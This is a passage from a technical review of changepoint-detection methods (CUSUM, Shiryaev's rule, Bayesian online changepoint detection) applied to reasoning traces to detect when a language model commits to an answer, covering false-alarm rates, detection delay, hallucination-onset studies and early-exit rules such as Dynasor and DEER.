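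On the oscillating traces, CUSUM lost 1.5 points of accuracy, compared with 8.7 for Dynasor and 14.6 for DEER, as we would expect if adding up evidence protects against brief dips. But the figures for the three groups imply an overall full-trace accuracy of about 62% for DeepSeek-7B on the 2025 AIME problems, while the main results give 41%. The table of correct and incorrect traces agrees well with the main results, so the breakdown by oscillation may come from a different set of traces or contain an error.

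CUSUM can filter out short dips, but it cannot distinguish a long period of temporary confidence from commitment. Baron and Malov formalize this for transient changes, in which the readings switch to a new distribution and later switch back. The largest value W has reached is also the likelihood-ratio statistic for a transient change, and it crosses the threshold at the same step as W. An alarm is therefore equally good evidence for a change that lasts and for one that will reverse.

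In the Python example from Boppana and colleagues, CUSUM would have raised a false alarm if the entropy of the forced answers had stayed low for long enough before step 38. A higher threshold prevents such an alarm only if CUSUM takes longer to reach it than the period of low entropy lasts.

Entropy doesn't identify the answer, so CUSUM could also miss a quick switch from one confident answer to another. W would fall slightly and then start climbing again.

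The monitor could keep updating the sum after an alarm. In the seven-reading example, an entropy of 1.1 at step 8 would lower W from 6.0 to 3.5, back below the threshold. That would be a useful correction for a person reading the trace, but a system that exits at the first alarm would already have taken the answer at step 7.

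## Bayesian online changepoint detection

A Bayesian monitor starts with a prior probability distribution over when the change will come and updates it after every reading. It outputs the probability that the change has already happened, whereas CUSUM outputs a score. Albert Shiryaev found the best alarm rule for a single change in the early 1960s, and *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) gave an algorithm for any number of changes. No published work appears to have applied this algorithm to a reasoning trace. It would suit traces in which the language model drops a provisional answer, but it estimates only the time since the last change, and commitment also requires that no further change occur before the trace ends.

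### Shiryaev's problem

Suppose that a change which hasn't yet come has the same probability ρ of arriving at every step. This probability is called the hazard, and it gives the changepoint ν a geometric prior:

P(ν = k) = (1 − ρ)ᵏ⁻¹ρ.

As with CUSUM, the readings follow f₀ before the change and f₁ from the change onwards. Shiryaev looked for the alarm time τ with the smallest average delay, E[(τ − ν)⁺], among all stopping times for which

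P(τ < ν) ≤ α.

These averages are taken over both the prior and the readings, so α limits the share of traces that get a false alarm. For a finite trace, this is easier to interpret than an average run length.

The solution is to track the posterior probability that the change has passed,

qₜ = P(ν ≤ t | Fₜ),

and raise the alarm when it first reaches a threshold. *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011) credits Shiryaev with the proof that this rule is optimal for independent readings and a geometric prior. A threshold of 1 − α is always safe. Whenever the alarm sounds, the probability that it is false is 1 − qₜ, which is at most α, so the average over all traces is at most α too. The exact threshold is usually a little lower, and *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) notes that one can usually find it only numerically. The same review adds that the rule is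 still close to optimal, as α approaches zero, for many kinds of dependent readings and for priors that are not geometric.

The monitor updates qₜ in two stages. Before it sees the reading, it allows for the chance that the change has just arrived:

uₜ = qₜ₋₁ + (1 − qₜ₋₁)ρ.

It then multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio of the new reading:

qₜ / (1 − qₜ) = exp(Zₜ) · uₜ / (1 − uₜ).

Here are the seven entropy readings that CUSUM flagged at step 7, this time with a hazard of 0.05.

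| Step | Entropy | Probability before the reading, uₜ | Probability after it, qₜ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.05 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.74 |
| 7 | 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.97 |

With α = 0.05, the alarm comes at step 7, as it did with CUSUM. The dip at step 3 raises the probability to only 0.23, and the next reading nearly cancels that rise.

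CUSUM keeps only the best-fitting starting point for the change, while the Bayesian rule adds up the evidence for all possible starting points, weighted by the prior. At step 7, the Bayesian rule gives a 61% probability that the change came at step 5, 15% that it came at step 3, 13% that it came at step 6, and 3% that it hasn't come yet. A monitor could report these probabilities along with the alarm, which would help a person who wants to know which part of the text came before the change.

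As the hazard ρ shrinks towards zero, the odds divided by ρ approach the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, which weights all starting points equally. In the example, this statistic is 637, of which the start at step 5 contributes 403. The natural logarithm of 403 is 6.0, which is CUSUM's value at step 7.

### The run-length recursion

Shiryaev's rule assumes one permanent change between two known distributions. Adams and MacKay drop both assumptions. They divide the readings into regimes, each with its own unknown parameters, and recursively track the run length rₜ, the number of readings since the last change. *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013) notes that Fearnhead and Liu derived the same recursion independently in 2007.

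The calculation needs a hazard H and a predictive probability, which is how probable the new reading is given only the earlier readings in the same run. For each possible run length, the algorithm multiplies the current probability by the predictive probability of the new reading. It then splits the product in two. A share of 1 − H goes to growth, where the run gets one step longer, and a share of H goes to a reset, where the run length returns to zero:

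growth: P(rₜ = r + 1, x₁, …, xₜ) = P(rₜ₋₁ = r, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) · P(xₜ | r) · (1 − H)

reset: P(rₜ = 0, x₁, …, xₜ) = Σ P(rₜ₋₁ = r, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) · P(xₜ | r) · H, summed over r.

The algorithm divides the joint probability for each run length by the sum over all run lengths, which gives the posterior distribution of the run length. It then adds the new reading to the record for each run before processing the next one.

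To apply this to the entropy readings, suppose each regime's unknown mean comes from a normal distribution with mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.4. Readings vary around their regime's mean with a standard deviation of 0.4, as before, and H is 0.05. The third reading, 0.3, then has the following effect.

| Run length before the reading | Probability | Readings in the run | Predictive density of 0.3 | Product |
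|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | none | 0.61 | 0.031 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 1.1, 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.372 |

The products add up to 0.42. Multiplying each by 0.95 and dividing by 0.42 gives probabilities of 0.07, 0.04 and 0.84 for run lengths 1, 2 and 3. The remaining 0.05 goes to run length 0. The low reading has made it slightly more likely that a new regime began at step 3, but one reading isn't enough to make that more likely than the longer run.

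### Turning the posterior into an alarm

Adams and MacKay's algorithm outputs a probability distribution over the run length, which is the time since the last changepoint. In one of their demonstrations, on magnetic-resonance measurements from a borehole, the plotted run length falls to zero close to the visible jumps in the data. A live monitor also needs a rule for deciding from this distribution when to report a change.

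If the hazard is constant, an alarm cannot rely on the probability of run length zero rising. The recursion assigns the same fraction H of every product to the reset, so this probability is always exactly H. In the example, it is 0.05 after every reading, regardless of the entropy. Evidence of a change appears only later, as probability shifts from long runs to short ones.

A short run length isn't a sign of commitment, because the recursion treats rises and falls in entropy alike. The language model may have just settled on an answer or just started to reconsider one. A commitment monitor would therefore have to compute the probability that the current regime has low average entropy and has lasted at least a few readings. It would also need a threshold for that probability, which Shiryaev's optimality proof doesn't supply when changes can recur.

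### Answers that the model later drops

Allowing several changes matters because some traces pass through more than one answer. In the trace Scalena and colleagues describe, 420 and 406 both appeared as candidates before the final answer of 49. If the language model was confident in each of them for a while, a single-change detector could not represent these shifts.

A small extension of Shiryaev's update shows the difference. Let the confident regime end with probability c at each step, so that

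uₜ = (1 − c)qₜ₋₁ + ρ(1 − qₜ₋₁),

where qₜ is now the probability that the current regime is the confident one. Suppose that the entropy stays at 0.2 for 20 readings and then returns to 1.0. With c = 0.01 and ρ = 0.05, qₜ falls below one half at the third high reading. Under the single-change rule it takes 20 high readings, because the rule has to overturn all the evidence from the confident period. CUSUM with a threshold of 4.6 would need 18 to fall back below it.

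The faster correction helps someone watching the monitor throughout the trace, but it does not help with early exit, because both versions would have passed 0.95 during the 20 confident readings. To avoid exiting too soon, the decision rule must account for the chance of a later reversal before it raises the alarm.

### From a change to a commitment

Like any last-exit time, commitment depends on steps that the monitor hasn't seen. If n steps remain and each carries a probability c of reopening the question, the confident regime survives to the end with probability (1 − c)ⁿ. The probability that the model has entered the confident regime and will stay there is therefore

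qₜ(1 − c)ⁿ.

At step 7 of the example, qₜ is 0.97. With a 1% chance of reopening at each step and 40 steps to go, the probability of no reopening is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 0.67. Multiplying the two gives 0.65, so 97% confidence in a change amounts to about 65% confidence in commitment. More evidence of the change could raise this only to about 67%. Even if qₜ were 1, reaching 95% would require five or fewer remaining steps, or a reopening rate of about 0.13% per step instead of 1%.

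The 65% is approximate. A model may reconsider a question and become less certain for a while without changing its answer, in which case it was committed to that answer all along. It may also switch quickly from one confident answer to another, which a monitor that tracks only entropy would miss.

A constant hazard also means that a regime's chance of ending doesn't depend on how long it has lasted, so one that has lasted 50 steps is as likely to end at the next step as one that has lasted five. Adams and MacKay's recursion doesn't require a constant hazard, because the hazard H can depend on the run length.

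Suppose, for instance, that half of all confident regimes are provisional and end with probability 0.1 at each step, while the other half are permanent. After r steps, the probability that the current regime is permanent is

1 / (1 + 0.9ʳ),

which is 63% after 5 steps, 89% after 20 and 96% after 30. A long run is now real evidence of commitment, because few provisional regimes last that long. But this conclusion rests entirely on the assumed mixture, which a researcher would have to estimate from finished traces. The reversals that Xu and colleagues counted wouldn't be enough, because many of them may be noise.

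### Choosing the hazard

The posterior at step 7 depends heavily on the hazard. It is 39% with ρ = 0.001, 87% with ρ = 0.01, 97% with ρ = 0.05 and 99.6% with ρ = 0.2. The hazard has a smaller effect on delay, because cutting it tenfold lowers the log-odds by only about ln 10, or 2.3. A typical reading after the changepoint adds 2, so the alarm comes one or two readings later.

Calibration traces could supply a starting value for the hazard. In the traces that Xu and colleagues used, the switch to low entropy came just over halfway through on hard problems and about a third of the way through on easy ones. In a hard problem's trace of 177 readings, the switch would come after roughly 95, which suggests a hazard near 0.01. To use this information fully, a monitor would have to estimate the problem's difficulty and the trace's length.

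The geometric prior also has the wrong shape, because it makes the first step the most probable time for the change and each later step less probable. If commitment were equally likely to occur at any of 100 steps, the hazard would be 1% at the first step, 2% at step 51 and 10% at step 91. With a rising hazard like this, the monitor would need more evidence to raise an alarm early in the trace than later.

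*On robust stopping times for detecting changes in distribution* (2018) objects that the rate in the geometric prior is "hardly known in practice". It also shows that with a positive rate, the Bayes rule does not control the maximal false alarm probability, which is the worst case over possible changepoints. Shiryaev's limit α applies to the false alarm probability averaged over the prior. When a model commits late, the monitor has more chances to raise a false alarm, so a rule can meet a 5% limit on a mixed set of problems while exceeding it on the hard ones. Users who care most about hard problems would need to check the false alarm rate on those separately.

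### Choosing the predictive model

The assumptions about the readings matter at least as much as the hazard. Shiryaev's rule gave a 97% probability of a change because it was given the average entropies in advance, 1.0 before the change and 0.2 after it. The run-length model with unknown means has to estimate both levels from the seven readings, and at step 7 it still gives a 59% probability that all seven belong to one regime. Most of the speed in the first calculation therefore came from setting in advance the entropy level that indicates confidence. A monitor that has to estimate that level during a trace will be slower.

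If the predictive distribution has thin tails, one extreme reading can look like a new regime. *Monitoring Deforestation Using Multivariate Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection with Outliers* (2021) adapts the method to data with outliers. In a reasoning trace, an outlier could be an answer forced while the language model is in the middle of a calculation.

Adams and MacKay also assume that readings within a regime are independent, so repeated readings can inflate a Bayesian monitor's posterior just as they inflate CUSUM's score. If the entropy of 0.3 at step 3 repeated three times, Shiryaev's posterior would climb from 0.23 to 0.97. Because the result looks like a probability, users may trust it more than a CUSUM score.

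### Cost and the Bagel algorithm

Each reading adds one more possible run length for the exact recursion to update, so the total computation grows with the square of the number of readings. Adams and MacKay suggest discarding the least probable run lengths once their combined probability falls below a threshold such as 0.0001, which keeps the average computation per step roughly constant.

Approximation matters little when forced answers are taken every 128 tokens. A trace with 177 readings needs about 16,000 small updates, a trivial amount of computation compared with running a language model 177 times. An approximation would be more useful for a monitor that reads the activations at every token, which would need about 50 million updates over 10,000 tokens.

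*Bagel* (Yang, Fearnhead and Grose, 2026) shows that discarding candidates can go wrong, because a changepoint that looks improbable now may become the best explanation after more data, and the algorithm can't recover it. Bagel merges neighbouring candidates instead. Merged candidates keep their separate locations but share one distribution for the parameters after the change. At each step, the algorithm merges the pair that would alter the overall distribution least, based on how probable the candidates are and how similar their parameters are. With at most 50 distinct distributions, a 10,000-token trace would need about 500,000 updates.

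In simulations with a change in the mean at step 1,000 and unknown noise, the exact method and Bagel with 50 distributions both took an average of 282 steps to detect the change. Pruning to the 50 most probable candidates took 306. The methods differed more in estimating when the change happened. Each approximation gave a set of dates meant to contain 95% of the probability computed by the exact method, and these sets missed that target by an average of 57 percentage points under pruning and 0.3 under Bagel. Pruning may be acceptable if the monitor only has to raise an alarm, but not if it also has to report when the change probably happened.

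Yang and colleagues choose the alarm threshold separately, by running each method on simulated data without a change and allowing false alarms in 5% of runs. Bagel allows for at most one change before each alarm, so it would have to restart after an alarm to follow a language model that changes its answer. Their real-data example, "Azure LLM inference traces", uses the number of tokens generated per request, averaged over five-minute intervals, and contains no reasoning text.

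### Bayesian models of generated text

Several groups have applied related Bayesian methods to generated text for other purposes. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) sampled many alternative continuations at each token of GPT-3.5's responses, recorded the distribution of final answers, and fitted a Bayesian changepoint model to the resulting series. In one response to a trivia question, the leading answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney, until token 34, when the distribution collapsed to Mia Sara. The changepoint model is fitted to the whole series at once, so it can locate such a change only after the response is complete.

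*Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) repeated the sampling on two 8-billion-parameter models, using 1.77 billion tokens for 100 multiple-choice questions. The answer distribution was flat or drifted slowly for long stretches, separated by sharp changes. The sharp changes give some support to a model with separate regimes, although the slow drift doesn't fit regimes with fixed parameters. The paper's changepoint method is retrospective and isn't Bayesian. A Bayesian step smooths the estimates between changepoints, but its 90% credible intervals contained the observed values only 48% to 64% of the time on the questions used for development.

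The closest online method is the two-state filter in *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (Song, Li and Liu, 2026). Its update has the same form as the reversible version of Shiryaev's rule, but it predicts whether the final answer will be correct. If a language model has firmly committed to a wrong answer, this filter should give it a low score, while a commitment monitor should raise an alarm. With a single numerical score as input, filtering made the probabilities more accurate in all nine test settings but ranked traces better than the strongest baseline in only one. Song and colleagues acknowledge that successive observations are highly correlated and describe the filter as a misspecified monitoring model.

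*Reasoning as a Dynamical System* (Abbas) comes closer to modelling reversals, using three hidden modes called Normal, Insight and Backtrack. Its monitor also predicts correctness, using a separate reward model's score for each step, and does not estimate run length. The results can't show how often a confident regime ends in a change of answer, which is the most important rate for a Bayesian commitment monitor.

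## Detection delay and false alarms on traces that end

CUSUM's guarantees assume a stream that continues until the alarm sounds, but a reasoning trace can end first. False alarms should therefore be measured as the risk of a false alarm per trace, and a monitor that needs more text than remains after commitment will miss the commitment. Itkin's study of hallucinations is the fullest measurement of this problem within single generated texts, and the fastest detectors in it failed on most cases.

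### From run length to risk per trace

Suppose that a monitor has an average run length of 100 steps and the model commits after 60. If every step carries the same risk, the chance of a false alarm before commitment is

1 − (1 − 1/100)⁶⁰ ≈ 45%.

In *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times*, Pollak and Tartakovsky (2007) prove that, for a class of processes used in changepoint detection, the distribution of the time to a false alarm approaches an exponential as the threshold rises. This supports assuming a constant risk of a false alarm. Roughly, the statistic keeps returning to low values, and each climb from there has the same small chance of reaching the threshold, nearly independent of the other climbs.

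Keeping the risk of a false alarm to 5% over 60 steps requires an average run length of about 1,170 steps. If the run length equals its guaranteed minimum of eʰ, CUSUM's threshold h has to rise from 4.6 to 7.1. With D = 2, as in the entropy example, Lorden's formula then gives a delay of 3.5 steps instead of 2.3.

| Average run length | Delay at D = 2 (steps) | Risk if the model commits after 20 steps | After 60 steps | After 150 steps |
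|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.3 | 18% | 45% | 78% |
| 500 | 3.1 | 4% | 11% | 26% |
| 1,170 | 3.5 | 2% | 5% | 12% |

The extra protection adds little delay here because each reading provides a lot of evidence. It adds more when readings are weak. In the earlier example where forced answers agreed with the eventual answer 60% of the time before commitment and 90% afterwards, D is only 0.23, and the same change in run length raises the delay from 20 steps to 31.

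Late commitment also raises the risk of a false alarm. A monitor that just meets a 5% limit when the model commits after 60 steps has a 12% risk when the model commits after 150.

Baron and Malov bound the risk over n steps directly, without going through the average run length:

P(false alarm within n steps) ≤ (n + 1)e⁻ʰ.

Setting h = log((n + 1)/α) therefore keeps the risk below α. For n = 60 and α = 0.05, this again gives 7.1. The bound holds for any two known distributions, provided the readings are independent. It is conservative. In the entropy example, a threshold of about 5.4 would be enough, because the true run length is about five times eʰ. For a trace of 177 readings, the bound gives a threshold of 8.2, still far below those Xu and colleagues used.

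These calculations require n, and a monitor doesn't know in advance how long the model will deliberate. Huang and Veeravalli (2025), in *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability*, solve this by letting the threshold rise during the stream:

hₙ = log(ζ(r)nʳ/α), for any r > 1,

where ζ(r) is the sum 1 + 2⁻ʳ + 3⁻ʳ + …. The chance of a false alarm then stays below α however long the stream runs. With r = 1.2 and α = 0.05, the threshold starts at 4.7, reaches 7.5 at step 10 and 9.6 at step 60. At D = 2, not knowing the length costs a little over one extra step of delay at step 60.

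None of these formulas is safe when readings depend on each other, so it is better to set the threshold from data. For AI agents that call tools, Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, recorded the highest score in each successful run and set the threshold at a high percentile of those maxima. If 5% of the maxima exceed the threshold, about 5% of similar runs will raise a false alarm, regardless of the dependence between steps. To detect commitment, the same method would use the highest score before the commitment time in each of many finished traces.

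### Delay and the text that remains

If R steps remain after commitment and the alarm takes d steps, early exit saves R − d steps when d is less than R, and nothing otherwise. A delay of 3.5 steps matters little when 40 steps remain, but if only three remain, the alarm comes too late to save any. In the short traces that Zhang and colleagues studied, the model committed on average only 17 to 31 tokens before its answer became readable. A monitor that forces an answer every 128 tokens would usually take no reading in that interval.

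Dubey's results show that detection depends strongly on how many steps remain after a run's first error. Dubey's monitor predicts each step of an agent's run from the previous ones and applies CUSUM to the prediction errors. It was tested on AFTraj-2K, an outside collection that included 771 failed runs. Of these failures, 61% ended within three steps of the first error, and the monitor caught none of them. It caught 51% of the 53 failures with at least nine steps left, and 4.8% of all failures.

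The length remaining after an error can also make one model look harder to monitor than another. Dubey's monitor caught 57% of failures in runs by a Qwen model and 38% in runs by Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same tasks. The Gemini runs had a median of four steps left after the error, compared with eight for Qwen. Among runs with similar numbers of steps left, the rates were 56% and 53%. The same problem could affect studies of commitment, because models differ in how much they write after settling on an answer.

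With so little time available, the average delay is less informative than the chance that an alarm comes in time to be useful. *Optimal Sequential Detection of Signals with Unknown Appearance and Disappearance Points* (2021) recommends measuring the probability of detection within a fixed window when a change lasts a limited time. Huang and Veeravalli instead fix the probability and measure the delay. They define latency as the smallest d for which the chance of a delay of d steps or more is at most δ, wherever the change comes, provided at least d steps remain. If δ is 10%, a latency of 12 steps means that at least nine in ten alarms come less than 12 steps after the change.

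A short stream also limits how small a change a monitor can detect. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, simulated 100-turn conversations in which a model's accuracy fell from 80%. With a false alarm target of 5% per conversation, the detectors caught 80% of the drops within 33 turns only when accuracy fell by about 50 percentage points. Pooling 18 conversations lowered the detectable drop to 10 points. A commitment monitor can't pool traces this way, because the simulated conversations all changed at the same turn, whereas each reasoning trace commits at its own step.

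### Averages that leave out misses

Suppose two detectors run on 100 traces, each with 40 steps left after commitment. The first catches 90 of them with an average delay of 10 steps. The second catches 30, with an average delay of 4. If the average covers only the caught traces, the second detector looks more than twice as fast. Counting each miss as a 40-step delay gives an average of 13 steps for the first detector and about 29 for the second. If generation stops at detection, the first detector saves two and a half times as much text.

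If a delay measure leaves out misses, a detector can even score better as it becomes less sensitive, because the changes it still catches tend to be obvious ones that it catches quickly.

Early alarms need to be treated separately because, although they save text, the answer may not be the one the model would have finally given. Scalena and colleagues report early alarms and misses separately for their commitment probe, and count a miss as zero tokens saved. Their delay figure covers only alarms that were not early, so it has to be read alongside the miss rate.

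### Hallucination onset as a measured case

Itkin's detectors detected the first token of a hallucinated passage rather than answer commitment. Hallucination and commitment can each occur without the other. A hallucinated passage can also end while the model is still writing, whereas commitment by definition lasts to the end of the trace. The study is still relevant because it measured detection delay within single generations, at matched false alarm rates, and counted misses.

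The data came from RAGTruth, a collection of texts that language models wrote from supplied source material. Of the 2,700 texts in the test set, 943 contained at least one hallucinated passage. The detectors received 33 numerical features for each token, describing the text, its consistency with the source and the probabilities the model had assigned. Itkin estimated that D was about 3.5 for these features, so the minimum delay at a run length of 100 is ln 100 / 3.5, or about 1.3 tokens.

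The table gives the average delay in tokens for the hallucinations each detector caught, with the share caught in brackets. The linear and tree-based detectors score one token at a time. The recurrent detector is a small neural network that also keeps a running summary of earlier tokens.

| Detector | Run length 50 | Run length 100 | Run length 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30.7 (35%) | 30.8 (31%) | 35.9 (20%) |
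| Tree-based | 14.4 (38%) | 17.9 (40%) | 21.4 (33%) |
| Recurrent, simple threshold | 11.2 (26%) | 13.4 (30%) | 14.0 (27%) |
| Recurrent, with CUSUM | 9.0 (19%) | 11.5 (24%) | 13.3 (32%) |
| Lorden's bound | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

At a run length of 100, the tree-based detector caught 40% of the hallucinations, although Itkin writes in summary that every detector caught under a third. It took longer than the recurrent detector to flag the ones it caught, so the choice between them depends on how serious a miss is.

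The recurrent detector was 19 tokens faster than the linear detector, mostly because it scored individual tokens better. Itkin attributes about 13 of those tokens to a nonlinear score, 4.5 to accumulating evidence with CUSUM, and 2 to the wider context, though the last gain was within the noise.

The average delay rises to between 56 and 66 tokens when Itkin includes misses and early alarms, counting each as a delay equal to the number of tokens left after the hallucination began. This average is more than 40 times Lorden's bound, while the delay among caught cases is about nine times the bound. The larger ratio is more relevant because Lorden's bound covers every change, not just those a detector catches.

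The combined figure doesn't separate misses from early alarms, and early alarms were probably common. If false alarms come every 100 tokens on average, then about 40% of the time one will precede a hallucination that starts 50 tokens in. Early alarms would also explain why the recurrent detector with CUSUM caught more hallucinations as the false alarm limit became stricter.

A run length of 100 tokens is lax for these texts, which average about 120 tokens. If false alarms occurred independently at a constant rate, about 70% of the texts without hallucinations would have at least one, though clustering would lower that share. Itkin calls this setting a 1% false alarm rate, which is correct per token, and points out that a 1% rate per document would require about one false alarm per 10,000 tokens.

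The average hallucinated passage is also only about 11 tokens long, so even a detected hallucination would often have ended before the alarm, while the bound assumes that the change persists. Commitment is easier to detect in this respect because evidence can keep accumulating until the trace ends.

### How a weak score multiplies the delay

Lorden's bound assumes that CUSUM adds up the true log-likelihood ratios. In practice, a monitor uses some other score, such as a classifier's output, and Itkin derives the delay that results. Let Y be the amount that the score adds to CUSUM's sum at each step, with a negative average before the change and a positive average after it. Write E₀ and E₁ for averages before and after the change, and let ω be the positive number for which

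E₀[exp(ωY)] = 1.

When the threshold h is high and the steps are independent, the average run length is roughly exp(ωh), and the delay is roughly h / E₁[Y]. Eliminating h gives

delay ≈ ln(average run length) / I, where I = ω · E₁[Y].

I is the score's information rate, the amount of usable evidence it extracts per step. For the true log-likelihood ratio, ω is 1 and I equals D. Itkin's theorem states that I can't exceed D for any other score. The proof uses the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, which says that for any function f of the readings,

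E₁[f] − log E₀[exp(f)] ≤ D.

If f = ωY, the choice of ω makes the logarithm zero, which leaves I ≤ D. The delay is therefore D/I times the best possible delay.

Discarding part of a reading lowers the information rate I. In the entropy example, suppose the monitor records only whether each entropy is below 0.6. The probability that it is below 0.6 is 16% before the change and 84% after it. Even the best score based on these records has an information rate of 1.14, compared with 2 for the full entropies. With a run length of 1,170, the delay rises from 3.5 steps to 6.2.

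Itkin's recurrent score had an information rate of 0.78, compared with a D of about 3.5, so the formula predicts a delay of 4.5 times the minimum, or 5.9 tokens. The measured delay was 11.5 tokens. Itkin attributes the remaining factor of two to the short timescale. Successive scores stay correlated over about 22 tokens, and the alarm comes sooner than that, so formulas for long streams don't fit. The standard long-run correction for correlation predicts a delay of about 126 tokens. The theorem therefore explains only part of the gap between the minimum and measured delays. It also doesn't account for the missed hallucinations, because it applies only to streams that continue until the alarm.

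Recalibrating the score by a constant factor can't help, because doubling every Y halves ω and leaves I unchanged. A more flexible recalibration raised I by only 12%. Itkin also added features that measured whether the model repeated its claims when sampled again. These features carried new information, but the detector retrained with them was no faster. Itkin concludes that combining 33 features into one score loses most of the evidence, and suggests that features taken from the model's internal activations might separate the two states better.

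### Monitoring across many traces

In a proposal without experiments, Xie argues that change detection should become a standard tool for monitoring deployed language models. The data are a long stream of exchanges with users, in which each prompt may depend on earlier replies. Many statistical guarantees assume that observations are exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't matter. Xie considers this assumption hard to defend when users adapt to the model and developers update it, and suggests looking instead for a change in the distribution of a score given everything that came before.

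Itkin presents the hallucination study as an application of this idea within a single generation. At this scale, false alarms need a limit per trace, because a reasoning trace ends, whereas average run length works well for a deployed service with no fixed end.

A commitment monitor could work both within each trace and across traces. Within a trace, it relies on a threshold set on earlier traces, which may fail when the model changes. When Dubey set a threshold on a Qwen model's runs and applied it to a Llama model doing the same tasks, 75% of the successful runs raised a false alarm. An operator could detect this by letting a random sample of flagged traces run to the end and recording how often the answer changes after the alarm. A rise in that rate across traces is the kind of shift Xie describes, and would be a reason to recalibrate or switch off early exit.

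The outer monitor would still need its own suitable threshold. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) argues that classical methods often assume a known or simple distribution before the change, which is impractical for the inputs and outputs of generative AI. Its method compares each new observation with a calibration set, places a bet on the result, and raises an alarm when accumulated winnings pass a threshold.

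### Figures to report

A study of live commitment detection should first state how it determines when the model committed to an answer and how far apart its readings are. The following figures would then let readers compare its monitor with others.

| Figure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| False alarms per trace | Share of traces with an alarm before the commitment time, broken down by how long the model took to commit |
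| Changed answers | Share of alarms after which the model would have finished with a different answer |
| Misses | Share of traces that end without an alarm, broken down by how much text remained after commitment |
| Delay | Median and 90th percentile in tokens, with misses charged the text remaining after commitment and early alarms left out |
| Timely alarms | Share of all traces with an alarm within a fixed number of tokens after commitment |
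| Net saving | Tokens saved over all traces, minus the cost of the readings |

False alarms and changed answers need separate rows because an alarm raised before the model commits can still return its final answer by luck. In the eight-step trace that went A, B, A and then stayed at A, an alarm at step 1 returns the final answer but is false because the model switches to B at step 2.

The number of test traces also limits how low a false alarm rate a test can establish. Şenol notes that if none of n clean streams raises an alarm, the 95% upper confidence limit on the false alarm rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 12 streams, that is 22%. Showing that a monitor raises false alarms on fewer than 5% of traces takes at least 59 clean traces if none raises an alarm, and more if any do.

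## Stopping when the answer repeats or looks confident

Most published early-exit systems use simpler rules than a sequential test. They stop the model when the odds for one answer pass a margin, when the last few forced answers agree, or when the model is highly confident in a trial answer. Stopping on agreement works on easy questions but often stops the model too soon on hard ones, because a forced answer can repeat for more than a thousand tokens before it changes. Stopping on confidence worked much better in the largest direct comparison, provided the threshold was very high.

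### Margin, agreement and confidence

A margin rule stops the first time the log-odds δₜ satisfy |δₜ| ≥ γ. It may also require the same answer to have led for several readings of δₜ.

An agreement rule makes the model give an answer at intervals and stops its reasoning once the last W answers are identical. *Efficiently Scaling LLM Reasoning with Certaindex* (2024) introduced a version called Dynasor, which assumes that once the answer is stable, "additional reasoning is unlikely to alter the outcome". Its default is W = 3, and an answer that comes with a hedging word such as "wait" doesn't count. Liu and Wang force an answer after every sentence and use W = 10.

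Yang, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, proposed DEER, which checks for an answer only where the model may be about to change course, such as at the word "Wait". At each of these points, the model gives a trial answer, and DEER stops the reasoning if the confidence in that answer exceeds a threshold. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) defines this confidence as the mean probability of the answer's tokens, while Min and colleagues, who reuse the measure, take the geometric mean. Both averages can stay high even when one token is doubtful. If a ten-token answer has nine tokens with probability 1 and one with probability 0.6, the whole answer has a probability of 0.6, but the mean is 0.96 and the geometric mean is 0.95.

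All these rules use only past readings, so their alarms are valid stopping times. The answer can still change after an alarm, and Liu and Wang's results for a 32-billion-parameter model show how much the frequency of these changes depends on the problems.

| Problems | Accuracy of full traces | Accuracy with W = 10 | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (simple facts) | 35.0% | 38.4% | 36.7% |
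| GSM8K (school maths) | 89.4% | 87.6% | 18.3% |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 91.0% | 55.0% | 74.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 33.3% | 14.1% | 76.5% |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 73.3% | 13.3% | 82.0% |

On the last three sets, the rule removed about three-quarters of the tokens or more. The answer typically didn't settle until 80% to 90% of the way through these traces, so the rule must often have stopped the model long before it committed to an answer. Liu and Wang conclude that the rule suits simpler tasks. When Min and colleagues reproduced the rule on three other models, average accuracy over five sets of hard problems fell by 23 to 59 points.

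### A margin of 2 and three equal signs

Zhang and colleagues tested a margin rule on their short yes-or-no traces. It stops at the first position where |δ| is at least 2 and the last three available readings favour the same answer. In the comparison of two sums, the answer when the rule stopped matched the final answer in 61 of 64 traces. In the three even-or-odd conditions, it matched in 50, 50 and 49 of 96 traces, which is about chance and far below the 88% minimum for a calibrated belief.

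The alarms came almost immediately. With the standard even-or-odd prompt, the answer came after 43.1 tokens on average, and the alarm came 42.9 tokens before it. In most traces, the alarm must have come before the model wrote anything. Three readings can't exist by that point, so a single reading must have met the condition on "available" readings. The result therefore mainly tests the model's first guess, which may be good enough to tell which of two sums is larger but is much less useful for telling whether a sum is even.

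Zhang and colleagues also tuned rules on training traces, separately for each condition, and tested them on held-out traces with stricter templates. Each tuned rule combines a margin, a minimum "progress" through the response, and a window of one or two readings. The last two columns of the table give the average number of tokens from either the alarm or the commitment time to the answer.

| Condition | Margin | Minimum progress | Window | Matches | Alarm to answer | Commitment to answer |
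|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even or odd, standard prompt | 1 | 0.65 | 2 | 29 of 29 | 6.6 | 3.5 |
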